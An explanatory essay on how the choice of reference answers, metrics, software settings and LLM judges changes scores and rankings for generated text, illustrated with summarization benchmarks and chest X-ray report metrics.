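# Why scores against expert-written reference answers are hard to compare across studies, and what a shared evaluation protocol would need

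## How an output is scored against an expert's answer

In a generative task, a system writes something, such as a summary of a news story, a translation, a report on an X-ray, or an answer to a medical question. ("System" here means whatever produces the text, whether one language model or a pipeline of several parts.) Evaluators often score the text by comparing it with a reference answer, or reference, which somebody, usually an expert, wrote beforehand for the same input. Readers then compare that score with scores from other papers, even though it depends on the reference and the scoring rules as well as on the system, and studies choose both differently.

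Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that once evaluators agree on the labels and the metric, they will all compute the same accuracy from the same predictions. With free text, many different answers can be right, and an answer can be good in one way and poor in another. Raschka gives the example of asking for a three-bullet summary of a technical report. One response gets the facts right but omits the main limitation, another covers every result but uses five bullets, and a third is concise but misstates a number. An answer key can't rank these three responses. A reference is only one of very many good responses, and in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of two decades of criticism, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) conclude that comparison with references becomes less reliable as tasks become more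 open-ended.

Scoring outputs against human-written references developed in translation and summarization. In the early 2000s, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of shared tests for summarization systems, had people grade each summary against a human-written one. BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, replaced human graders with formulas that count the word sequences an output shares with the reference. Gehrmann and colleagues found that by 2022 almost all commonly used metrics for generated text relied on references. Language models have since taken over much of the grading, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge.

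Evaluators score an output in three broad ways. Reference-based scoring uses a formula or a judge to measure how close the output is to the reference. Reference-free evaluation relies on the source material or on general criteria such as fluency. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (*A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, 2025) say it is appealing because it is difficult to cover all the good answers with a few references. Rubric-based scoring uses a list of criteria, often a separate list for each question, and the judge typically marks each criterion as met or not met. For research reports, the list may consist of nuggets, which are single facts that a good report should contain.

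Many benchmarks mix these methods. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, gives its LLM judge the case, an expert's solution and a ten-part rubric. In *RAVEL* (2026), where an LLM judge also used both a reference and a rubric, removing the reference reduced the judge's agreement with human preferences more than removing the rubric did. Adding a rubric doesn't solve the problem that experts differ, since someone still has to decide what the rubric includes.

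### The choices behind a score

Researchers first have to choose who writes the reference answers. Nagl and colleagues took 581 exam cases, with their solutions, from a journal for law students, and legal experts on their own team wrote the solutions to 15 new cases. The writers then need instructions. DUC asked them to summarize a set of articles in 100 words, which is so short that every writer has to leave things out, and they don't all leave out the same things.

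Even detailed annotation guidelines (the written instructions for people who write references or rate outputs) can leave gaps that affect scores. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) examines a benchmark in which annotators mark personal information in customer-service texts in six languages. When two annotators marked the same stretch of text, they agreed on its type about 97% of the time. They mostly disagreed about where a stretch begins and ends, such as whether a title is part of a name or a country code is part of a phone number. Some disagreements went to a third pass. For the rest, the benchmark's software kept the first annotator's version as the reference in 98.7% of cases, a default that no released description of the benchmark mentioned.

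Scores also depend on the number of references. In 2003, DUC had four human summaries for each set of articles, any one of which could serve as the reference. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) tested how the number of references affects rankings. Nenkova and Passonneau had ten human summaries for each of three article sets, ranked five of the ten using references drawn from the other five, and compared the result with a ranking that used nine references. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, averaged 0.41 with one reference, 0.65 with two and 0.87 with four. The same summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on which single reference was used. They settled on four or five references as a compromise between effort and stability. Three article sets are a small basis for a general rule, and a longer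 or looser task may well need more references.

Evaluators usually cut two texts into units to compare them. DUC cut the reference into clauses but the output into sentences. The size of the unit matters because sentences hold several claims. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports an average of about five claims per sentence in two collections of summaries. If one of the five claims in a sentence is false, a study that scores sentences can give it 0, while a study that scores claims gives it 4/5.

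Evaluators must also choose what counts as a match. In another of Raschka's examples, an exact string comparison rejects "The capital is Madison" when the reference reads "Madison". DUC's graders estimated how much of each reference unit the output expressed, in steps of 20%. Many rubrics allow only "met" or "not met", and some evidence supports that restriction. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, LLM judges' agreement with people was about 20 percentage points higher on a two-level scale than on one that also allowed partial credit. *DRBench Pro* (2026) found a difference in the same direction for all three judges it tested. But part of this gain is automatic, because merging "partly met" with "not met" removes every disagreement between those two verdicts. Merging them also discards any information that partial credit carried.

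The units then need weights, and the weighted units need adding up. DUC gave every unit of the reference the same weight and took the average. Nenkova and Passonneau's alternative, the pyramid method, gives a fact one point for each reference summary that contains it, and divides the output's total by the best total possible for the same number of facts. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a benchmark whose experts set the weights by hand, from 1 for "nice-to-have" to 3 for a core finding. Its score is the weighted share of criteria met:

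coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not.

Weights do not always matter much. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, tried other weights on its rubrics, and no model moved more than one position in the ranking. If one system meets every criterion that a second system meets, no set of positive weights can put the second ahead. Weights matter more when systems meet different criteria.

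Last, a person or a model has to apply the rules. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams. The highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass. LLM judges are cheaper, but their scores also depend on how they are set up. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, show that scores for the same responses can change when only the judge model changes. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, kept the judge model, prompt and random seed the same and changed only the format of the judge's reply. The judge repeated its own verdict on only 47.2% of 500 items.

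### Agreement beyond chance

Studies often report how far their raters (the people who judge outputs) agree, and the plain percentage can mislead. Two raters who both answer "match" most of the time will agree often without looking very hard. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

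Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 statements matches a reference. Both choose "match" for 40 and "no match" for 30, so they agree on 70%. The first rater chose "match" 50 times in all and the second 60 times. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.40. Now suppose both choose "match" for 65 statements and "no match" for 5, and each chooses "match" 80 times in all. They still agree on 70%, but chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.06.

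Expert judgments of research reports look more like the first case. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts chose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs. On average, two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.41.

### Two systems and two experts

These choices can change the result even when the outputs stay the same. For example, system X states facts A, B and C, and system Y states A, D and E. Expert 1's reference contains A, B, C and D, while expert 2's contains A, D and E. The simplest score is recall, the share of the reference's facts that appear in the output.

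| Scoring rule | X (A, B, C) | Y (A, D, E) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1's reference, recall | 3/4 | 2/4 | X |
| Expert 2's reference, recall | 1/3 | 3/3 | Y |
| Expert 1's reference, A and D essential, all or nothing | fail | pass | Y |
| Expert 1's reference, weight 3 for A and D, 1 for B and C | 5/8 | 6/8 | Y |
| Both references, pyramid method | 4/5 | 5/5 | Y |

This can happen without either expert being wrong. Expert 1 may have thought B and C worth mentioning, and expert 2 may have had less room. The third and fourth rows keep expert 1's exact reference and change only the correctness criteria (the rules for what an output must contain to count as correct), which is enough to put Y ahead. In the last row, A and D earn two points each because both experts list them, and the other facts earn one each, so the highest possible total for three facts is 5.

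Fact E does not appear in expert 1's reference, and it is impossible to tell from that reference alone whether E is an error or a true and useful addition. E does not affect recall. If a study also computes precision, the share of the output's facts that appear in the reference, X scores 3/3 and Y scores 2/3 against expert 1. Y scores lower because it includes E, which expert 2 considered part of a good answer.

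### Three kinds of comparability

In the strictest sense, two studies are comparable only if a score of 70% means the same thing in both. Kulshreshtha and colleagues measured how far a score moves when only the reference changes. They treated each annotator's markings as a system's output and scored them first against the benchmark's reference, then against a fresh set of markings by an expert reviewer. The first annotator's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 91.62 to 86.67, and the second's fell from 88.79 to 86.79. The benchmark's reference was largely a copy of one annotator's markings or the other's, most often the first's, which inflated the earlier scores. The size of the drop is therefore specific to this benchmark and may be quite different for free text. Scores also change with the judge. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of office work, found that weaker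 judge models gave higher marks, and it advises against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard.

A reader may be content with the same ranking. The usual measure is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of systems, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D), and, if there are no ties, compute

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

If one study ranks four systems P, Q, R, S and another ranks them Q, P, R, S, the studies agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Systems X and Y form only one pair, so changing the expert, which reverses their order, changes tau from 1 to −1.

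Changes that affect systems' scores often leave their ranking the same. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found that people disagreed widely about which documents were relevant, but their judgments put search systems in very nearly the same order. Random disagreements tend to cancel out in an average, but a consistent bias toward certain systems does not, and LLM judges can have such a bias. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges re-decide 4,000 comparisons that users had already voted on, covering nine systems. Tau with the users' ranking ranged from 0.89 (2 of the 36 pairs of systems in the opposite order) to 0.17 (15 pairs). The judge with the lowest tau, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, favored Anthropic's systems much more strongly than the users did.

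Tau can also be high because there are few systems or because their scores are far apart. Jha compared expert raters with crowd workers on 2,885 items where each group was unanimous. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the items but still ranked the six models in the same order, giving a tau of 1.00. Jha estimates that changing the raters would change at least one model's rank with a probability of 0.28 with six models, 0.86 with ten models spread over the same range of scores, and over 0.99 with twenty.

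Finally, a reader may want two studies to agree only on whether a difference between two systems is real or could be luck. Studies that rank the systems the same way can still disagree on this, because one may find a clear lead where the other finds a gap too small to trust. In the Hindi part of the data that Kulshreshtha and colleagues examined, the first annotator led by 3.97 points under the benchmark's reference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 7.14. Under the reviewer's reference, the same annotator trailed by 1.30 points, with an interval from −4.39 to 1.55. They do not claim a statistically significant reversal, since the second interval includes zero. They do show that the reference changed the gap by 5.27 points, with an interval well above zero.

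Some differences would disappear if the same study were repeated. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes leaderboards on which the same LLM judge graded the same contest several times. The top model never changed, but two to seven of the nine gaps between neighboring positions were too small to distinguish from noise. In Han and Kim's data, the users' votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of systems. Two of the judges reached the same clear verdict as the users on 22 of those pairs. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 and picked the users' winner in 7.

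## News and other summaries: the same systems ranked against different human summaries

Several summarization datasets contain four or more human summaries of the same text, so researchers can test directly how far a ranking depends on the reference. They can score the same outputs against one person's summary and then another's, and see whether the systems' ranking changes. Most of these tests involve ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. According to Reiter's short history of the field, *NLG Evaluation* (2026), by 2010 reviewers expected summarization papers to use ROUGE.

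### What ROUGE counts

ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are runs of N consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. If m is the number of n-grams that the output and the reference share, then

recall = m / (n-grams in the reference)

precision = m / (n-grams in the output)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-L compares whole texts by finding the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with or without other words in between. It uses the length of that series as m and divides it by the number of words in each text. Early evaluations often reported only recall, while recent papers mostly report F1, usually multiplied by 100.

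Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the new budget". The output "The new budget was rejected" shares four words with it, so recall is 4/6, precision is 4/5 and ROUGE-1 is 0.73. The two sentences share two word pairs ("the new" and "new budget"), and their longest common series is "the new budget". A second output, which gets the decision wrong, scores higher on all three versions:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
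|---|---|---|---|
| The new budget was rejected | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| The council approved the new budget | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Such errors may cancel out over thousands of long summaries, but the evidence for that is weak. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which five people rated each output for 100 news articles. ROUGE did not correlate significantly with the ratings of either content or language.

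When a text has several references, ROUGE scores the output against each one and then takes either the maximum or the average, a choice that can change how systems rank. Suppose output P scores 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 against three references, and output Q scores 0.40 against all three. P ranks higher by the maximum (0.60 to 0.40), but Q ranks higher by the average (0.40 to 0.33), because the average also counts P's weak resemblance to the other two references.

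### One set of outputs and a hundred draws of references

In *References Matter* (2025), a team from LMU Munich and Utrecht University used three datasets to test how the choice of reference summary affects evaluation. SummEval has 100 news articles with eleven human summaries each: the highlights that CNN or the Daily Mail published with the article, and ten summaries that crowd workers wrote later. GUMSum has 48 documents from 12 genres, each with five summaries written under fairly strict guidelines. The team also used 489 news documents from DUC2004, most with four summaries of up to 75 characters, about the length of a headline. Four language models (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o) summarized all the texts. For SummEval, the team also had the outputs of 16 older systems from 2017 to 2019.

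The team first scored the human summaries against one another. These should score well if each is good enough to serve as a reference. Their average ROUGE-L scores, out of 100, were 28.5 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC2004. A system summary with a ROUGE-L of 28 may therefore be about as close to a given person's summary as another person's summary would be.

The human scores also varied widely within each article. On SummEval, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores among the human summaries of one article were about 35 points apart on average. The 20 systems' outputs for one article spanned less than 20 points, and the four language models' outputs spanned far less. The comparison is rough because the team scored each system's output against all eleven references but each human summary against the other ten. Four models would also tend to span a smaller range than eleven people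 because there are fewer of them, but that can't explain the smaller range across all 20 systems.

Variation within single articles could average out over a dataset, so the team went on to test the rankings. For each text they drew one human summary at random, scored every system against it, averaged the scores over all texts and ranked the systems. They did this 100 times and computed Kendall's tau for every pair of the resulting rankings. Besides ROUGE and BLEU, they tested three metrics that don't depend on exact word matches:

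- METEOR also matches synonyms and words with the same stem, and takes word order into account.
- BERTScore turns each word into a vector that represents its meaning in context, and measures how similar the vectors in the two texts are.
- BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings to predict how good a text is, given a reference.

These are the average values of tau when each text had a single reference:

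| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so an average tau of 0.62 means that two ROUGE-L rankings put about 36 pairs in opposite orders on average, even though the outputs and the formula were identical. With BLEURT, the average was about 13 pairs. Some draws agreed much less. The two ROUGE-1 rankings that disagreed most had a tau of −0.06, about what two unrelated rankings would give.

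Rankings became more stable with more references. On SummEval, ROUGE using the maximum score across references needed five to ten per text to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging the scores worked better, and with more than three references, averaged ROUGE-L was more stable than BERTScore. But part of this improvement comes from overlap between the samples. Any two draws of ten references from the same eleven share at least nine, so their rankings will agree more than those from two fresh sets of ten would, and five to ten is probably an underestimate.

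The experiment may understate the problem in another way. Each draw mixed different writers across the articles, so one writer's habits could not affect the whole dataset. Most summarization datasets, however, have one reference per text, often from a single source whose habits affect every score. The CNN and Daily Mail highlights are an example. When the team treated the highlights as a system's output and scored them against the ten crowd workers' summaries, the word-overlap metrics put them below the systems' outputs in all cases but one. Earlier critics had found that the highlights contain facts that aren't in the article and references to other articles.

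### Why DUC2004 gave stable rankings

Nearly every metric ranked the four models consistently on DUC2004. The researchers suspect the 75-character limit is responsible, because it leaves little room for summaries to differ in ways that matter.

Another possible reason is that the models were further apart on DUC2004. Scored against all references, their ROUGE-L ranged from 32.8 to 41.7 on that dataset, and no two models were closer than about 2.5 points. On GUMSum, all four fell between 34.2 and 35.3. If a new set of references moved each model's score up or down by one point, it could reorder the models on GUMSum but not on DUC2004. Similarly, the four models' BERTScores on GUMSum were within 0.23 points of each other, and BERTScore had the lowest tau in the table. DUC2004 also has ten times as many texts as GUMSum, so random variation averages out more. The experiment can't separate these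 explanations, so it gives no strong reason to think that short references are safer in general.

Four systems are also too few for precise figures, since swapping two neighbouring systems in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. ROUGE with the maximum and ROUGE with the average are the same when there is only one reference, but the team reports them separately. For ROUGE-2 on GUMSum, they got 0.35 for one and 0.42 for the other, presumably because the random draws differed. A difference of that size between two metrics on GUMSum therefore means little. The team lists as limitations the small number of systems, the small datasets and the possibility that the language models had seen some of the texts in training. They also generated only one summary per model and text, so the results don't show how much a model's summaries of the same text vary.

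### A stable metric can still be wrong

A metric that ranked the systems alphabetically would have a tau of 1, so the team also compared the metrics with people's ratings. For SummEval they used existing expert ratings of the 16 older systems. For GUMSum they hired three master's students in computational linguistics, who rated the models' summaries and the human ones from 1 to 5 without knowing which were which.

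For individual summaries, the correlation between metrics and ratings was weak on SummEval and weaker on GUMSum. Adding references improved the correlation on SummEval but made no difference, or made it slightly worse, on GUMSum. With only one reference, BLEURT, the most stable metric on SummEval, usually agreed with the experts less than ROUGE did. *References Matter* recommends preferring model-based metrics when a benchmark has a single reference. That advice is sound if the aim is a repeatable ranking, but it is much less certain that the ranking will be correct.

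The GUMSum ratings also raise doubts about the references themselves. The students rated four qualities, which gives 16 comparisons between a model's average and the average of the human summaries. The models were ahead in nine, level in one and behind in six:

| Writer | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 |
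| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 |

Most of these gaps are small. But if a model's summary is as good as the reference or better, its distance from the reference no longer measures how bad it is. Reiter makes this objection to reference-based metrics in general, arguing that it makes no sense to score outputs by their resemblance to human writing when they can be better than it.

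### The same formula in different software

Two studies can use the same outputs and references and still report different ROUGE scores, because ROUGE programs prepare the texts differently before comparing them. Some reduce words to their stems, so that "rejects" matches "rejected". Some drop very common words such as "the". They also differ in how they split a text into words and whether they cut long summaries off at a fixed length.

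In a short text, these settings can affect the score more than anything the system did. For the earlier reference "The council rejected the new budget" and the output "Council rejects new budget", ROUGE-1 is 0.60 if the program compares the words unchanged, 0.80 with stemming, and 1.00 if the program also drops "the".

*CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing the passages in which scientific papers discuss earlier work, measured the effect on real outputs. While rebuilding earlier systems, its researchers found that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about 3 points when they replaced the Hugging Face version of ROUGE with the files2rouge package. They traced the difference to stemming, which files2rouge applied by default and the Hugging Face version did not. They also saw effects from word splitting and the removal of common words. The best and worst of the four language models in *References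 Matter* were 1.6 ROUGE-1 points apart on SummEval, so a gap of that size between two papers could come entirely from the software.

Differences in how studies compute ROUGE are the easiest problem in this section to fix. *References Matter* names its ROUGE package, SacreROUGE, and lists the settings: stemming, common words kept and no length limit. If a paper also gives the version, anyone who has the outputs and the references can recompute the scores, but they can't recover what different reference writers would have written.

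### The pyramid method

In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (2002), Lin and Hovy examined the human grading in DUC's 2001 evaluation. People agreed so little that Lin and Hovy concluded one reference summary was too few. Graders who judged the same material twice gave the same judgment only 82% of the time.

The pyramid method of Nenkova and Passonneau uses differences between writers to judge which facts matter, weighting each fact by the number of writers who included it. First, several people summarize the same texts under the same instructions. An annotator then finds passages in their summaries that express the same fact, and each fact becomes a content unit, at most a clause long. The units form a pyramid, with the few that every writer included at the top and the many that only one writer included at the base. Finally, the annotator marks which units a new summary contains.

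One of their examples comes from four summaries of news about the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. All four mention that two Libyans were formally accused, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three give the year of the indictment, 1991, so that unit has a weight of 3. Three writers used "indicted" and the fourth used "accused". An annotator can see that these mean the same thing here, but ROUGE would count them as different words.

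Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4, three of weight 3, and many of weights 2 and 1. A new summary contains four units, with weights 4, 3, 1 and 1, for a total of 9. The best possible four units have weights 4, 4, 3 and 3, for a total of 14, so the summary scores 9/14, or 0.64. A summary with both weight-4 units and any two of the three weight-3 units gets full marks, so several different summaries can be perfect. A fact that none of the writers included has a weight of 0 but still counts toward the length, so a summary is marked down for including it even if it is true and useful.

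The pyramid method reduces the influence of any single writer, but only if it uses summaries from enough writers. One person's summary of news about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 on a pyramid built from three other summaries and 0.52 on one built from nine. The larger pyramid gave high weights to four facts that this summary lacked, such as the collapse of the airline's talks with Cathay Pacific. Nenkova and Passonneau also looked at pairs of summaries whose scores clearly differed when nine references were used. Scoring with one reference reversed the order of such a pair 8% of the time. With two references this happened 3% of the time, and with four it almost never happened.

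They also compared the pyramid with the word-overlap program that preceded ROUGE. The program's ranking of five summaries had an average correlation with the nine-reference pyramid's ranking of only 0.12 with one reference and 0.35 with four. Small pyramids did far better (0.87 with four references), but they had an advantage because they were being compared with another pyramid. Word overlap may also be better at ranking systems over a whole dataset than at ranking five summaries of the same news.

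The method's main drawback is that somebody has to write four or five summaries for every set of texts, and somebody else has to find the matching facts by hand. Four 100-word summaries contained 34 to 40 different facts, and ten contained about 60, so each additional writer added new facts to match. The annotation seems fairly reliable. When two annotators each built a version of one pyramid, the scores for the same summaries differed by at most 0.08, but the annotators were Nenkova and Passonneau themselves. Current tests of research reports don't use this procedure, but their nuggets are a similar way of checking a text for separate facts.

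### How researchers evaluate summaries in 2026

ROUGE is still common. *References Matter* found it in 79% of the summarization papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and BERTScore in 44%. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025, about 22% of which dealt with summarization. ROUGE and BLEU remained among the main metrics throughout that period, and papers that adopted a newer metric usually reported it next to the old ones.

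The largest change is the arrival of LLM judges. They appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their judge against human judgments. Most LLM judges of summaries work without a reference, so a different set of human summaries wouldn't change their scores, but the judges can be biased. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected over 94,000 verdicts from nine small models that compared human summaries with machine ones. It reports biases that vary with how much the two summaries overlap and recommends that judges of summaries use more than a simple comparison.

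Researchers who validate their judges often still use SummEval. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares a panel of LLM judges with the human ratings of SummEval's 1,600 system summaries. Those summaries come from the 16 systems of 2017 to 2019, so a judge that agrees with people about them may still do poorly on the fluent summaries that current models write. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) describes a similar problem with ROUGE, which gave GPT-3, an early large language model, significantly lower scores than older systems trained for the task, even though people strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries.

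Researchers disagree about whether models now summarize better than people. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared reference summaries with the outputs of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets that included very long documents, science news and European legal texts in 24 languages. Crowd workers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for coherence. People did better here than in *References Matter*, even though the models are much newer. The tasks may explain the difference, since GUMSum asks for one sentence about one document. The two studies also used different kinds of raters.

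Liu and colleagues found that the scores also depended on how an error was defined. Many studies count any statement that isn't in the source text as a hallucination. By that rule, the human summaries of science news were less accurate on average than the models' summaries, because the human writers had added background to help the reader. When Liu and colleagues checked the same statements against outside sources, the human summaries scored higher for accuracy than they had before.

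## Chest X-ray reports: the same findings written in different styles

A radiologist who examines a chest X-ray writes a report for the doctor who ordered it. The Findings section describes what the images show, and the Impression section gives the main conclusions. AI systems can now draft such reports, and researchers usually test a system by comparing its drafts with reports radiologists wrote in routine care.

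Hospitals have large numbers of chest X-ray reports that can serve as reference answers. MIMIC-CXR, a widely used dataset, contains 227,835 reports and 377,110 images from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. But the radiologists were writing for colleagues, without shared instructions like those DUC gave its summary writers. One may list every normal structure, while another writes only that there is no acute abnormality. *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports may also leave out stable or minor findings, so they don't record everything in the image. Most exams have only one report, so a study usually can't check its scores against a second radiologist's version.

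### How the metrics decide what matches

Researchers still report ROUGE and BLEU for this task, but they have also developed metrics that compare medical content.

CheXbert-F1 is the F1 score between the disease labels of a generated report and those of the reference report. The labels come from CheXbert, a language model that marks which of 14 common observations a report mentions as present, such as an enlarged heart or a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The metric ignores wording and which lung is affected.

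RadGraph-F1 compares more of the text. A trained model turns each report into a graph, with body parts and observations as nodes and the relations between them as edges. The score is the average of the F1 scores for matching nodes and matching edges. Nodes match only if their text is the same, so "heart size" doesn't match "cardiomediastinal silhouette", which describes both the heart and the area around it.

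RadCliQ combines several metrics into one score, and lower is better. Its developers asked radiologists to count the errors in a set of reports, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the count from BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph-F1 and the similarity of CheXbert's internal vectors for the generated and reference reports.

Two newer metrics use LLM judges. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to list the findings on which an output and its reference agree, and to count six types of error, such as a false finding, a missing finding or a wrong location. The score uses only errors that could change a clinical decision:

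GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

If there are no matched findings, the score is 0.

GREEN gives every significant error the same weight. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, weight each abnormal finding by its importance: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change the patient's treatment, 0.25 if it is minor but worth recording, and 0 if it is harmless or normal for the patient's age. If the output gets the details of its findings right, the score is

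CRIMSON = (weight of correct findings − weight of false findings) / weight of all findings in the reference

A significant error of detail, such as naming the wrong lung, reduces the credit for a finding. A second formula keeps negative scores above −1. Baharoon and colleagues leave out normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they mention.

Suppose the reference reports an urgent pneumothorax (air that has escaped around the lung, weight 1) and a moderate pleural effusion (weight 0.5). Output A reports only the pneumothorax, and output B reports only the effusion. Each has one match and one significant omission, so both score 1/2 on GREEN. On CRIMSON, A scores 1/1.5, or 0.67, and B scores 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If the reference and both outputs also report a normal heart, both GREEN scores rise to 2/3, while the CRIMSON scores stay the same.

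Developers usually validate these metrics on ReXVal, a set of 200 reports for 50 MIMIC-CXR exams in which six radiologists counted the errors. The radiologists often disagreed, and Ostmeier and colleagues calculate that two of them differed by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) note in *RadRef* that the 200 texts are real reports about other patients, which the dataset's creators chose because they scored well on some metric. A metric that does well on ReXVal may therefore do worse on the errors AI systems make.

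### Rewriting the references

Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, tested how much the scores depend on the radiologist's style. They worked with a radiologist to sort differences in style into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Headings or continuous prose; what goes in Findings and what in Impression | A possible diagnosis in both sections, or only in the Impression |
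| Completeness | All normal findings, or mainly the key abnormal ones | A list of normal structures, or "No acute abnormality" |
| Granularity | Small structures or whole organs; measurements or descriptions | A heart-to-chest ratio of 0.55, or "mild cardiomegaly" |
| Language | Synonyms, expressions of doubt, ways of saying that something is absent | "No pleural effusion", or "pleural spaces are clear" |

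They then used a language model, OpenAI's o3, to rewrite existing references in 12 ways, each changing one aspect of style. In their method, ReRef, they first prompt the model to rewrite a report in a given style without adding information (the generator prompt). They then prompt it to check whether the new version has the same clinical meaning and is in the requested style (the verifier prompt). If the rewrite fails either check, the model tries again, up to five times. They excluded impossible rewrites. For example, the model can't add measurements to a report that has none without inventing them.

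Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, ten for each combination of dataset and type of rewrite. Two radiologists judged each pair, and a third and, if necessary, a fourth settled disagreements. In 92.7% of pairs, the rewritten report was at least as realistic as the original. The rewrite made no difference to what a treating doctor would do in 98.8% of pairs, made up of 89.4% that the radiologists called equivalent and 9.4% with minor discrepancies. The other six pairs had major discrepancies.

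The radiologists were told to treat a full list of normal findings and a report of only the key abnormalities as equivalent. The 98.8% therefore means that the two versions would lead to the same treatment, not that they contain the same information. This seems the right standard for a test of style, although a researcher who wants systems to document normal findings could object.

### How far the scores moved

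Jeong and colleagues scored nine systems on four datasets with nine metrics, first against the original references and then against each type of rewrite. The systems wrote only the Findings section. Since their outputs stayed the same, any change in a score came from the reference.

In one example from IU X-ray, a dataset of mostly normal exams, the reference mentions a stable granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule) in the left lung and several normal findings. CheXagent's output, from one of the nine systems, misses the granuloma but agrees with the normal findings. GREEN gives it 0.833, which is what five matches and one significant error would produce (5/(5 + 1)). The rewritten reference keeps the granuloma but condenses the normal findings into a more general statement. GREEN's judge no longer counts any of the output's more specific statements as matches, so the score falls to 0.

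Neither score is obviously fairer, because the output missed the only abnormality in the reference. But the same output shouldn't get nearly the best possible score against one reference and the worst against another when both would lead to the same treatment. CRIMSON's formula leaves out normal findings, so condensing them shouldn't change its score.

To compare the metrics, the team calculated how much each rewrite changed the average score for each of the 36 combinations of system and dataset. They divided these changes by the metric's standard deviation across the 36 combinations, then measured the width of the middle half of the results. The table gives this width for five metrics, both averaged over the 12 types of rewrite and for the worst type. The RaTEScore metric matches medical terms and allows for synonyms.

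| Metric | Average | Worst type of rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.083 | 0.345 |
| GREEN | 0.245 | 0.739 |
| RaTEScore | 0.384 | 1.443 |
| RadCliQ | 0.512 | 1.101 |
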